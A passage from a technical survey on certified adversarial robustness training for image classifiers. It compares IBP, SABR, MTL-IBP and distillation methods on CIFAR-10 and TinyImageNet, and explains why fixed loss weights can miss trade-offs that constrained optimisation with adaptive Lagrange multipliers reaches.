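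Gowal and colleagues found it necessary to start the perturbation radius ε at zero and raise it slowly. Starting at the full radius is difficult because the intervals can widen at each layer, and the bounds can become very large in an untrained deep network. Training may begin with a short period on the clean loss alone. Earlier work used at most one epoch, and Kaulen and colleagues allowed up to five. ε then grows exponentially for the first quarter of the ramp-up phase and linearly for the rest. The final training radius can exceed the certification radius, which Gowal and colleagues found helped networks generalise.

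Shi et al. (2021) made the ramp-up much shorter with a special initialisation and an extra penalty. One part of the penalty discourages the IBP bounds from exploding, and the other keeps active and inactive ReLUs in balance. The penalty's weight is a constant multiplied by $1-\epsilon/\epsilon_{\text{train}}$, so it falls linearly to zero as ε rises to the training radius. The penalty therefore affects the course of training but does not appear in the final loss. Papers often write the constant as λ, but it is unrelated to the multiplier on a robustness constraint.

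On CIFAR-10, Nurlanov and colleagues removed the radius schedule from several methods, and all of them got worse on a score combining clean accuracy with the average certified radius. Without the schedule, adding clean loss at κ = 0.8 improved both the accuracy and the robustness of their IBP baseline. Their method gives each training input its own radius, the largest at which IBP can currently certify it, up to a cap that rises during training. At 75% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, this raised the average certified radius from 9% to 18% of the maximum. The radii change with the network during training, but κ stays fixed, and no step compares the network's overall robustness with a required level.

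Gradual tightening can also help when a requirement turns out to be unattainable, but the schedules here are only meant to keep training stable. They proceed as planned regardless of the verified loss.

### A search over all the settings

The result depends on κ, α, τ, the training radius and the schedules, so a comparison of two methods can be decided by how carefully each was tuned. Mao and colleagues retuned existing methods and found that much of the reported advantage of newer ones disappeared. On MNIST at radius 0.3, MTL-IBP's published certified accuracy was 0.52 percentage points higher than IBP's. After retuning, it was 0.10 points higher.

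Kaulen and colleagues searched for a whole trade-off curve for each method. They used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next settings to try. For each method and benchmark, they trained 300 networks, with 100 trials for each of three random seeds. They scored the trials with fast incomplete verifiers, then checked a selection of networks from the resulting curve with a complete verifier. The main benchmarks were CIFAR-10 at radii 2/255 and 8/255, and TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, at 1/255. All the networks in the main study had the same seven-layer convolutional architecture.

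The search was limited to networks above certain minimum accuracies, such as 60% clean and 40% certified on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The certified minimum was a robustness requirement, but the search applied it only to finished networks, so checking whether a setting met it required a full training run.

The table compares Mao and colleagues' retuned results with networks that Kaulen and colleagues picked from their curves as similar or better. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent.

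| Benchmark | Method | Mao and colleagues | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 | 69.18 / 55.99 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 67.60 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 |
| | SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 80.15 / 64.44 |
| | MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.87 / 64.54 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.51 / 35.28 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 48.25 / 32.59 | 52.47 / 34.41 |
| | SABR | 52.71 / 35.34 | 56.06 / 34.26 |
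| | MTL-IBP | 54.28 / 35.41 | 54.18 / 35.27 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 26.77 / 19.82 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 28.44 / 22.14 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| | SABR | 30.58 / 20.96 | 42.10 / 27.42 |
| | MTL-IBP | 35.97 / 27.73 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

The largest gain was for SABR on TinyImageNet, with clean accuracy up 11.5 points and certified accuracy up 6.5. Most of the other gains were in clean accuracy. No method was best in every setting. At the two smaller radii, SABR was best where clean accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP was best where certified accuracy was high. At 8/255, all four methods contributed to the combined trade-off curve, and plain IBP and CROWN-IBP were strongest where clean accuracy was high. IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP gave nearly identical results on an additional benchmark, MNIST at radius 0.3.

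Some of these differences are too small to be meaningful. The search trained each configuration only once, so a configuration could appear on the curve because of a lucky run. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the configurations with three seeds, the standard deviation reached 0.5 points, and they treat smaller differences as insignificant. By this standard, SABR and MTL-IBP tie on certified accuracy in the table for CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

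### What the best settings have in common

Kaulen and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in accuracy each setting explained. The starting and final values of κ were highly important for IBP on every benchmark, as were τ for SABR and α for MTL-IBP. The training radius mattered for IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and on TinyImageNet, and for SABR on every main benchmark. Schedule length and attack settings also had an effect.

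For IBP, the best networks usually kept more clean loss than earlier work had. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that later researchers had been wrong to drop the transition from clean to verified loss. Their published settings make it possible to estimate the multipliers. They defined the final κ as the starting κ times a factor, and the "end" values they list appear to be that factor, since some are larger than the starting κ. On that reading, the IBP networks from the two ends and the middle of each curve had these values:

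| Radius | Clean / certified accuracy (%) | Final κ | λ | Training radius ÷ certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 75.26 / 54.29 | 0.89 | 0.12 | 1.25 |
| 2/255 | 71.40 / 55.54 | 0.51 | 0.96 | 1.03 |
| 2/255 | 69.18 / 55.99 | 0.18 | 4.6 | 1.00 |
| 8/255 | 62.20 / 28.33 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 1.01 |
| 8/255 | 56.87 / 32.83 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 8/255 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 0.46 | 1.2 | 1.47 |

As expected, a larger λ goes with higher certified accuracy and lower clean accuracy, but the size of the effect is hard to predict from λ alone. At 2/255, λ grows 37-fold from the first network to the third, but certified accuracy rises by only 1.7 points. At 8/255, λ barely changes between the last two networks, yet certified accuracy rises by 2.5 points and clean accuracy falls by almost 6. The larger training radius probably accounts for much of that change, although other settings differed too.

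The values of α and τ depend heavily on the radius. In the published CIFAR-10 configurations at 2/255, α was 0.001 or 0.002 and τ was between 0.012 and 0.029, so training was mostly adversarial, with only a small contribution from IBP. At 8/255, α was between 0.22 and 0.5, equivalent to a λ between 0.28 and 1, and τ was between 0.31 and 0.5. The search covered values from 0.001 to 0.5 for both parameters. Some of the best configurations were at one of these limits, so better values may lie outside the range.

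Varying only the weight takes less compute than a full search. Kaulen and colleagues tried 20 values of α for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10, keeping all other settings at the values its inventors had chosen. The resulting curve was competitive with the full search, although at 2/255 the full search did better at some points. This approach works only if someone has already found good values for the other settings, and it doesn't show whether changing the weight can reach every trade-off.

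### Little progress at the larger radius

Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has risen little since 2018, when Gowal and colleagues reached about 32%. Eight years later, the highest figure among the configurations that Kaulen and colleagues list is 35.74%, from an MTL-IBP network with 51.87% clean accuracy.

Better verifiers would not help much at 8/255, because the networks themselves lack robustness. In the tests by Mao and colleagues, the MTL-IBP network withstood attacks on 36.02% of inputs at this radius and had a certificate for 35.41%, so a perfect verifier could add at most 0.61 points. The gap was larger at 2/255, where the figures were 67.69% and 64.41%.

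Certified training loses the most in clean accuracy at this radius. An adversarially trained network in the same benchmark had 78.71% clean accuracy and withstood attacks on 35.93% of inputs, about the same share as the MTL-IBP network, which had 54.28% clean accuracy. But the verifier couldn't certify any of the first ten inputs it tried on the adversarially trained network. Choosing the MTL-IBP network therefore means giving up 24 points of clean accuracy to get proofs, with almost no gain in measured resistance to attack.

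### How test-set tuning inflates the figures

Kaulen and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 searches to see how much tuning on the test set had inflated their results. This time they tuned on a validation set made from 20% of the training images, then measured the chosen networks on the test set. At 2/255, every trade-off curve was strictly worse than the one tuned on test data, and at 8/255 this was true almost everywhere. Part of the drop could come from having fewer training images, unless the networks were retrained on the full training set after the search.

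The problem is especially serious when a fixed weight is used to meet a requirement. Suppose a designer tries many values of κ and keeps the first network that reaches 60% certified accuracy on the test set. This favours networks that happened to do well on those images, so certified accuracy may well fall below 60% on new ones. Choosing κ on validation data and using the test set only once, at the end, would give an unbiased estimate.

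### Learning from a robust teacher

Two papers from 2026 change the term that is traded off against the verified loss. Both use distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. In both papers, the teacher is an adversarially trained network with the same architecture as the student, and it is accurate and empirically robust but hard to certify.

De Palma trains the student to imitate the teacher's features, meaning the values that enter the last layer. His main method, CC-Dist, adds a penalty to the CC-IBP loss for the distance between the student's features and the teacher's. The penalty uses both the features at the attacked input and their IBP bounds, mixed with the same α as the main loss. In all the main experiments, the penalty's weight is fixed at 5 divided by the number of features.

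AD-CERT, the method in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, leaves the verified loss alone and replaces the attack loss in MTL-IBP:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\|\,P_{\text{student}}(x_{\text{adv}})\big)+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ver}}.$$

Here $P$ is a network's predicted probability for each class, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities at the attacked input are from the teacher's at the clean input. An ordinary attack loss keeps falling as the correct class's margin grows, but the distillation term is smallest at a finite margin. If the teacher gives the correct class a probability of 0.90 and another class 0.05, the student's best margin between them is $\ln 18$, or about 2.9. The distillation term penalises larger margins, so a given α does not have the same effect as in MTL-IBP.

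The results, again as clean and certified accuracy in per cent, stand beside two methods without a teacher:

| Benchmark | CC-IBP (De Palma) | CC-Dist (De Palma) | AD-CERT | MTL-IBP (Kaulen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83 / 63.51 | 81.59 / 64.43 | 79.21 / 65.08 | 79.87 / 64.54 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13 / 34.89 | 55.18 / 35.05 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 54.18 / 35.27 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31 / 26.45 | 43.86 / 27.61 | 40.06 / 28.19 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

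The first two columns are averages over six runs and give the clearest evidence for distillation. Training with a teacher raised clean accuracy on all three benchmarks and certified accuracy on two. At 8/255, the change in certified accuracy was within the statistical uncertainty. Adding distillation to SABR and MTL-IBP gave no significant gain at that radius either, and De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have a fundamental limit there. SortNet, which has a different architecture that limits how fast its outputs can change, reaches 40.39% certified accuracy at the same radius.

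Comparisons across the other columns are less reliable because the groups used different tuning and verification procedures. Even so, the TinyImageNet row weakens AD-CERT's claim to the best certified accuracy, since a carefully tuned MTL-IBP network trained without a teacher scored 2.5 points higher at nearly the same clean accuracy.

It is also unclear which kind of distillation works better. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CC-Dist reached 59.80% certified accuracy when retrained under the AD-CERT paper's conditions, compared with 65.20% for AD-CERT. De Palma had reported 64.43% for CC-Dist. According to the AD-CERT paper, the teacher is the main remaining difference between the two methods, and more tuning might narrow the gap.

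AD-CERT's experiments on TinyImageNet also show that a larger weight on the verified loss does not always increase certified accuracy. As this weight, α, fell from 0.05 to 0.0005 across eight values, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped sharply once α became too small. A large α kept the student's IBP bounds tight but reduced its actual robustness. A moderate reduction in α made the student more robust, and a complete verifier, which can prove more than IBP, could still certify it. With a very small α, the student became too hard to verify.

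## Which trade-offs a fixed weight can reach

A search over fixed weights only finds networks that are optimal for some weight. The shape of the trade-off curve determines whether these networks cover every useful trade-off. The mathematics applies to any pair of losses, and the small examples are not about robustness. Direct evidence from certified training is limited.

### The multiplier as a price

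Let $f(\theta)$ be the average clean loss and $g(\theta)$ the average verified loss. The best clean loss available at constraint level $b$ is

$$P(b)=\min_\theta f(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad g(\theta)\le b.$$

Lowering $b$ removes networks from the search and adds none, so $P(b)$ either stays the same or rises.

Training with a fixed weight λ minimises $f+\lambda g$. This is the same as finding the best network at each level and then comparing the levels:

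$$\min_\theta\,[f(\theta)+\lambda g(\theta)]=\min_b\,[P(b)+\lambda b].$$

If $P$ is differentiable and the best level lies inside the range, the slope of the right-hand side must be zero there, so $P'(b)+\lambda=0$. The multiplier that belongs to level $b$ is therefore

$$\lambda^*=-P'(b).$$

A curve is convex if the straight line between any two of its points never passes below it. When $P$ is convex, the level with zero slope minimises rather than maximises the weighted sum, so the weight $\lambda^*$ selects it.

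The multiplier $\lambda^*$ is the rate at which the best clean loss rises as the limit $b$ on verified loss is tightened. If $\lambda^*=4$ at $b=0.50$, tightening the limit to 0.49 raises the best clean loss by about 0.04. This estimate is accurate only for small changes. On a convex curve, it understates the rise in clean loss from a large tightening and overstates the fall from a large relaxation.

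### An example where every level has a weight

Take the problem of minimising $(\theta-2)^2$ subject to $\theta^2\le b$. The objective pulls θ towards 2, and the constraint keeps it within $\sqrt b$ of zero. For $b$ between 0 and 4, the solution is $\theta=\sqrt b$, so

$$P(b)=(2-\sqrt b)^2,\qquad \lambda^*=-P'(b)=\frac{2}{\sqrt b}-1.$$

| b | θ | P(b) | λ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.25 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
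| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 3 |

At $b=4$ the constraint no longer raises the minimum of the objective, and the multiplier is zero. As $b$ approaches zero, the multiplier grows without bound. At $b=1$ the multiplier is 1, which predicts that tightening the limit to $b=0.25$ will raise the minimum by 0.75, but the actual increase is 1.25.

A fixed weight gives the same solutions as the constrained problem. For example, minimising $(\theta-2)^2+\lambda\theta^2$ gives $\theta=2/(1+\lambda)$, which is 1 for λ = 1 and 0.5 for λ = 3. Ramirez and colleagues prove this result in general for convex, differentiable objectives and constraints. At the constrained solution, the weighted sum has zero slope when the right multiplier is used as the weight, and a convex function with zero slope is at its minimum.

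Someone who wants $b=0.25$ still has to know that the right weight is 3. If a stretch of the curve is straight, all the levels along that stretch share one multiplier, so minimising the weighted sum could return any of them.

### An example where no weight works

Ramirez and colleagues also give a problem in which fixed weights fail completely: minimise $\cos x$ subject to $\sin x\le b$, with $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ and $b$ between 0 and 1. The cosine falls and the sine rises as $x$ increases, so the best $x$ is the largest the constraint allows, $x=\arcsin b$. The trade-off curve is $P(b)=\sqrt{1-b^2}$, a quarter circle that bulges upwards, and the multiplier is $\lambda^*=b/\sqrt{1-b^2}$.

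For $b=0.6$, the multiplier is 0.75. Using it as a fixed weight gives these values:

| x | cos x | sin x | cos x + 0.75 sin x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| arcsin 0.6 ≈ 0.64 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.25 |
| π/2 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |

The weighted sum has zero slope at the constrained solution, as the formula for $\lambda^*$ requires, but this point is its maximum over the whole range.

Changing the weight doesn't help. For any $w\ge 0$, the second derivative of $\cos x+w\sin x$ is $-\cos x-w\sin x$, which is negative inside the range, so the sum is concave and its minimum is at an endpoint. If $w<1$, the minimum is at $x=\pi/2$, which violates the constraint. If $w>1$, it is at $x=0$, which satisfies the constraint with slack but has the worst objective value in the range. If $w=1$, both endpoints are minima.

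Ramirez and colleagues adapted this problem from the blog post *Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?* (Korshunova and Degrave, 2021), which compares gradient descent to a pebble rolling down a tilted plane. On a curve that bulges upwards, the pebble ends in one corner or the other, and changing the weight only changes which starting points lead to which corner. With a weight of 0.75 in the cosine problem, gradient descent from $x=0.5$ ends at $x=0$, even though the other endpoint has a lower total.

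### Points above the convex envelope

Most trade-off curves are less extreme than a quarter circle, but a smaller bulge can hide some of the solutions. Suppose that training could produce only three networks:

| Network | Verified loss | Clean loss | Weighted sum at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| B | 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.05 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.95 |

All three are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative improves one loss without worsening the other. If the limit on verified loss is 1.1, B is the best network that meets it. But B does not have the lowest weighted sum for any fixed λ, because A's is lower whenever λ is below 0.75 and C's is lower whenever λ is above 0.25, and these ranges together cover every value of λ.

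On a graph with verified loss on the horizontal axis and clean loss on the vertical, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line of slope −λ. Minimising the sum lowers this line as far as possible while it still touches an attainable point. The line can touch A, C or both, but not B, because B lies above the segment joining them. A fixed weight can reach only points on the convex envelope of $P$, the highest convex curve that never rises above it. *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (2022) notes that trade-off curves in general can be non-convex and even disconnected.

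Near such a bulge, a tiny change in the weight can change the result a lot. The best network is A when λ is just below 0.5 and C when λ is just above it. *Machine learning method for enforcing variable independence in background estimation* (2025), a paper on training networks for particle physics, describes the same limit and adds that nobody can determine the shape of the curve in advance. Ramirez and colleagues explain that checking for a bulge near the required level would require solving the constrained problem first.

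The envelope limits only the global minimum of the weighted sum. Gradient descent can stop at a local minimum, so a fixed weight may still produce a network on a part of the curve that is convex but lies above the envelope. Korshunova and Degrave warn that the outcome then depends on the network's initial weights as well as on λ.

The constrained problem can reach every Pareto-optimal trade-off, including those that a fixed weight misses. If $b$ is set to the verified loss of a Pareto-optimal network, that network is a solution, because any other network that met the constraint with a lower clean loss would have no higher verified loss, contradicting Pareto optimality. An algorithm still has to find the solution.

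Tchebycheff scalarisation also uses fixed weights, but it minimises the largest weighted loss instead of their sum, with each loss measured from a reference value. In the cosine problem, minimising the larger of $\cos x$ and $\tfrac43\sin x$ gives the point where they are equal, which is $\sin x=0.6$. According to the survey *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025), this method can reach both convex and concave parts of the curve, but the maximum isn't smooth, so gradient-based training converges slowly. The trainer still has to find the weight that gives the required level.

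### Mixing two networks

Randomising between A and C can meet the limit on average without using B. Choosing each network with probability 1/2 gives an average verified loss of $(1.5+0.7)/2=1.1$ and an average clean loss of 0.4, which is lower than B's 0.5. Other probabilities give the other points on the segment between A and C, so mixtures can reach every part of the envelope that the curve misses.

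The Lagrangian gives the same figure. At λ = 0.5, the lowest weighted sum is 0.95, and subtracting $\lambda b=0.55$ leaves a lower bound of 0.4 on the clean loss. The best single network has a clean loss of 0.5, so the duality gap is 0.1. Allowing mixtures closes this gap by adding solutions that the original problem excluded.

*Optimal Model Activation Policies for Inference Networks of Large Language Models* (2026) uses this geometry in a setting unrelated to robustness. The attainable combinations of error and cost form a convex set, so every Pareto-optimal policy minimises cost plus λ times error for some λ.

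An average may not be enough for certified robustness. If the coin is tossed once, before release, there is an even chance of shipping A, which breaks the limit. If it is tossed for every query, an input that only C certifies is protected half the time, and an attacker who keeps trying will eventually face A. The certificate always holds only for inputs that both networks provably classify correctly.

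With cross-entropy, averaging the predicted probabilities avoids the randomness. Let $p_A$ and $p_C$ be the probabilities that the two networks give the correct class at any input within the perturbation radius. Because the negative logarithm is convex,

$$-\ln\!\big(\tfrac12p_A+\tfrac12p_C\big)\;\le\;\tfrac12(-\ln p_A)+\tfrac12(-\ln p_C).$$

The average of the two verified losses is therefore an upper limit on the combined classifier's worst-case loss. The combination has a clean loss of at most 0.4 and a worst-case loss of at most 1.1, without selecting one of the networks at random. But it needs both networks for every prediction, so it takes twice the computation and is no longer a network of the original size.

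### Whether certified training has such gaps

Neural network training is not convex, so the convex guarantee doesn't apply to it, but the trade-off curve can still be convex. Replacing θ with $\varphi^3$ in the quadratic example makes the objective, $(\varphi^3-2)^2$, non-convex in φ. The attainable pairs of losses stay the same, so every level between 0 and 4 still has a weight that selects it.

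A convex loss function does not guarantee a convex trade-off curve either. Korshunova and Degrave keep the losses and optimiser fixed, and changing only the model turns the curve from convex to concave. Cross-entropy is convex in the network's scores, but the shape of $P$ depends on which scores the network can produce.

The closest evidence from certified training is in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023), which introduced MTL-IBP. MTL-IBP's loss is a weighted sum, so the envelope limit applies to it. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, clean accuracy was 57.15% and certified accuracy 33.84% at α = 0.3, compared with 53.35% and 35.44% at α = 0.5. Over a wider range of α, clean accuracy fell steadily as α rose.

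These results rule out anything as extreme as the cosine problem, where every weight ignores one of the objectives, but there could still be a smaller bulge between the values of α that the researchers tried. We can't tell from Kaulen and colleagues' fronts whether this bulge exists, because their search changed many hyperparameters at once.

Those fronts also plot accuracies, whereas the envelope limit applies to the losses in the weighted sum. Rescaling an axis nonlinearly can change whether a curve is convex. In the cosine problem, minimising $\cos^4x+w\sin^4x$ gives $\sin^2x=1/(1+w)$, so some weight reaches every level from 0 to 1 except 0 itself. The set of solutions hasn't changed, but the curve is convex when the axes show fourth powers. Average loss doesn't even determine accuracy, since networks with the same average loss can have very different accuracies.

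*On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) compares clean accuracy with IBP loss, so only one of its axes is a loss. It finds that larger reductions in IBP loss come with larger drops in clean accuracy. Exp-IBP, which averages the logarithms of the attack and verified losses, achieved better trade-offs than MTL-IBP, which uses a weighted sum. With positive weights, the global minimum of a weighted sum is always Pareto-optimal, so another network could beat the MTL-IBP network on both losses in the sum only if the optimiser had failed to find that minimum. The comparison also uses clean accuracy, which isn't part of the MTL-IBP loss, so Exp-IBP's better trade-offs don't by themselves show that weighted sums miss good solutions.

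In a separate study, De Palma and colleagues trained with five values of α at each radius and computed near-exact worst-case losses for 100 validation images. Five points are too few to reveal a small bulge. Even with more points, a perfect optimiser would return only points on the envelope, so a curve drawn through them would look convex whatever the true shape of $P$.

A better test would keep every other setting fixed, measure the two training losses themselves, and look for a range of verified losses that no weight produces. Repeating the test with finer steps in λ and several random seeds would show whether the gap was real. A straight stretch of the curve can also leave a gap, so the tester would then need another method to find networks inside the gap that lie above the envelope.

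If a coarse sweep of weights skips a level, that is only weak evidence that no fixed weight can reach it. Two experiments by Ramirez and colleagues, neither about robustness, show this. In a small classification task, they wanted the average predicted probability of one class to be at least 70%. A weight of 1 gave 54% and the next weight they tried, 2.15, gave 75%, but they say a finer sweep might well find a weight in between that gives 70%. The seven runs of their sparsity search left between 25.3% and 84.5% of a neural network's parameters active, and several came close to the 50% target. Fixed weights can therefore reach intermediate levels in at least one non-convex problem.

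In certified training, MTL-IBP, which uses a fixed weight, has also outperformed AdvIBP, which balances the same two kinds of loss with a specialised optimiser. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, AdvIBP reached 47.14% clean and 33.43% certified accuracy, well below MTL-IBP on both measures. De Palma and colleagues credit careful tuning of the weighted sum, and they suspect that better initialisation and regularisation also helped. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) describes similar results for networks that learn several tasks, where well-tuned weighted sums match or beat specialised optimisers. These results suggest that ordinary training choices can matter more than any bulge the curve may have.

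### When robustness is a preference

A fixed weight makes sense when the designer knows how much clean performance to trade for a gain in robustness. Suppose a fraction $q$ of inputs come from an attacker who always finds the worst perturbation. The expected loss is $(1-q)$ times the clean loss plus $q$ times the worst-case loss. Replacing the worst-case loss with the verified loss gives the IBP training loss with $\kappa=1-q$. If one input in ten is an attack, $\kappa$ is 0.9 and $\lambda$ is about 0.11. This assumes cross-entropy is a fair measure of harm, and it overstates the loss from attacks because the verified loss is an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

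A designer who cares only about the total doesn't need a constraint level and loses nothing if a fixed weight can't reach the points above the envelope. Such a designer would never choose network B, because at every exchange rate at least one of A and C has a lower total.

Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties are often more natural for soft preferences and for quantities with no clear threshold. In those cases, a hard limit would separate acceptable from unacceptable networks more sharply than the problem justifies. A fixed weight also keeps training simple, with one loss and no extra variables to update.

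If a contract demands 60% certified accuracy, a network with 59% fails, however accurate it is on clean inputs. If the designer would accept 59% in return for two more points of clean accuracy, the 60% is a preference rather than a requirement. Ramirez and colleagues warn that fixed weights make the two hard to tell apart, because lowering a weight relaxes the requirement but can look like routine tuning. Raising $b$ also relaxes the requirement, but does so explicitly.

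A search over fixed weights can still meet a requirement if someone checks each trained network against it, but the resulting clean loss depends on the shape of the trade-off curve. In the three-network example with a limit of 1.1, the search finds only A, which exceeds the limit, and C, which meets it but has a clean loss 0.1 higher than B's.

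## Adjusting the multiplier during training

In a search over fixed weights, the required level can be checked only after each training run ends. Training with an adaptive multiplier compares the verified loss with the constraint level $b$ throughout a single run and adjusts the weight on robustness accordingly. The mathematics applies to any differentiable constraint, but the experiments in this section concern fairness, sparsity and similar requirements, and none tests robustness, certified or empirical.

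### The alternating updates

With a verified-loss constraint, the min-max problem from the first section is

$$\min_\theta\,\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]+\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}_{\text{ver}}]-b\big).$$

Training approaches it by alternating two small steps, one down in the network's weights and one up in the multiplier:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\nabla_\theta\big(\mathcal{L}+\lambda\mathcal{L}_{\text{ver}}\big),\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta(\mathcal{L}_{\text{ver}}-b)\big).$$

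The first step can use any standard optimiser, such as Adam. The derivative of the Lagrangian with respect to λ is the constraint violation, so the second step needs only the value of the verified loss, which the next training step has to compute anyway. λ is kept at or above zero because a negative value would reward a higher verified loss.

The number η is the dual step size. If the verified loss is 0.50, the limit is 0.30 and η is 0.1, then λ rises by 0.02.

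Ramirez and colleagues note that λ usually starts at zero, which assumes no trade-off in advance. Training then begins as ordinary clean training. Gowal and colleagues' schedule for κ also starts with clean training, but it then raises the equivalent λ to 1 regardless of the verified loss. With an adaptive multiplier, the constraint violation determines how fast λ rises and where it stops.

### The quadratic example

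Take the quadratic problem from the previous section, minimising $(\theta-2)^2$ subject to $\theta^2\le 1$. For any λ the Lagrangian is smallest at $\theta=2/(1+\lambda)$. With η = 0.5 and exact minimisation over θ between updates, the multiplier moves as follows:

| Update | λ | θ | Violation, θ² − 1 | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.80 | −0.36 | 1.44 |
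| 2 | 1.32 | 0.86 | −0.26 | 1.29 |
| 3 | 1.19 | 0.91 | −0.17 | 1.18 |
| 4 | 1.11 | 0.95 | −0.10 | 1.11 |
| Limit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first violation is so large that λ jumps past its correct value of 1. The constraint then holds with slack, the objective gets worse, and λ falls back. Close to the solution, each update multiplies the remaining error in λ by about $1-\eta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. A step size of 0.5 halves the error each time, while 0.05 removes a twentieth. With a step size above 2, each update overshoots by more than the error it was correcting, so λ does not converge.

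### Accumulated violations and noisy batches

A neural network takes only one or a few gradient steps between updates, too few to reach a minimum, so the violation partly reflects how little training the network has had. Unless λ has been clipped at zero, it equals its starting value plus η times the sum of all violations so far. Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024) explain in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* that a long period of violation leaves λ too large, and training then pushes the constrained quantity well below its limit. The multiplier comes down only as negative violations accumulate, and repeated cycles of this kind produce oscillations.

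The radius schedule in certified training also complicates adjusting λ, because the verified loss grows with ε even when the weights stay the same. The two-unit network from the first section has a verified loss below 0.70 until ε reaches about 0.15. With a limit of 0.70 and a linear ramp to 0.2, λ would stay at zero for the first three quarters of the ramp. A large untrained network has the opposite problem, since it violates almost any limit from the start and λ grows before the network has learned anything. Holding λ at a fixed positive value during the ramp and adapting it afterwards would avoid both problems but leave less time for λ to settle.

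Mini-batches add noise to the updates of λ. If the verified losses of individual inputs have a standard deviation of 1, their average over a batch of 128 has a standard error of about 0.09. With η = 0.01, this noise moves λ by less than 0.001 per update and mostly cancels out over time. A larger η makes λ fluctuate more.

The alternative is to update λ once per epoch, using the whole training set. This is practical with a bound that takes as little compute as IBP, and it needs no gradients. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, or 391 batches of 128, so the step size η must be about 391 times larger to move λ at the same rate as per-batch updates.

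### Why the cosine problem defeats plain updates

Smaller steps and less noisy measurements don't help with the cosine problem, minimising $\cos x$ subject to $\sin x\le b$. At $b=0.6$ and the correct multiplier of 0.75, the solution is a maximum of the Lagrangian, with a second derivative of −1.25, so gradient descent moves away from it. Near the solution, each round of updates multiplies the area of a small region of $(x,\lambda)$ values by $1+1.25\,\eta_x$, where $\eta_x$ is the step size for $x$. The dual step size doesn't affect this factor, so no choice of step sizes makes the iterates converge.

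Ramirez and colleagues found that plain gradient descent-ascent either oscillates around the solution or stops at an endpoint. The sine has zero slope at $x=\pi/2$, so the constraint contributes no gradient there, however large the multiplier λ becomes. λ can then grow without bound even though the problem has a solution.

Exact minimisation over $x$ fails too, because the minimiser jumps from one endpoint to the other as λ crosses 1. λ therefore stays near 1, while $x$ is $\pi/2$ in 60% of the updates and 0 in the other 40%. The average of $\sin x$ is 0.6, exactly the limit, and the average of $\cos x$ is 0.4. This is the same kind of random mixture as the one built from networks A and C in the previous section. *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan, 2018) constructs a two-dimensional problem in which, for every multiplier, the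 minimiser is a corner that violates the constraints. The plain method cannot converge there because no single pair of solution and multiplier is stable.

### Proportional-integral control

Proportional-integral (PI) control, a standard technique for thermostats and other feedback systems, adds a response to the change in the violation. Let $e_t$ be the violation at step $t$, here the verified loss minus $b$. The update is

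$$\lambda_{t+1}=\max\big(0,\;\lambda_t+\eta\,e_t+\omega(e_t-e_{t-1})\big).$$

The η term accumulates violations as before. Over successive updates, the ω terms add up to an amount proportional to the current violation, so ω is called the proportional gain. With ω = 0, the update is plain gradient ascent.

Suppose the verified loss has just fallen from 0.50 to 0.40 and the limit is 0.30. With η = 0.1, plain ascent raises λ by 0.01. With ω = 1, PI control changes λ by 0.01 − 0.10 = −0.09. The constraint is still violated, but the loss is falling fast enough that λ can start to decrease before it overshoots. If the loss had risen instead, λ would have increased faster than under plain ascent.

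Sohrabi and colleagues show why ordinary momentum, which helps when training a network, tends to hurt when updating the multiplier. Positive momentum is equivalent to a negative proportional gain with some averaging, so for a given violation it raises λ more when the violation is shrinking than when it is growing.

Ramirez and colleagues solved the cosine problem with PI control. They used a step size of 0.01 for $x$, a dual step size of 0.3 and a proportional gain of 12, starting from $x=0.5$ and λ = 0. After 1,000 iterations, both $x$ and λ had reached their correct values at every constraint level tested, from 0.1 to 0.8.

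### The augmented Lagrangian

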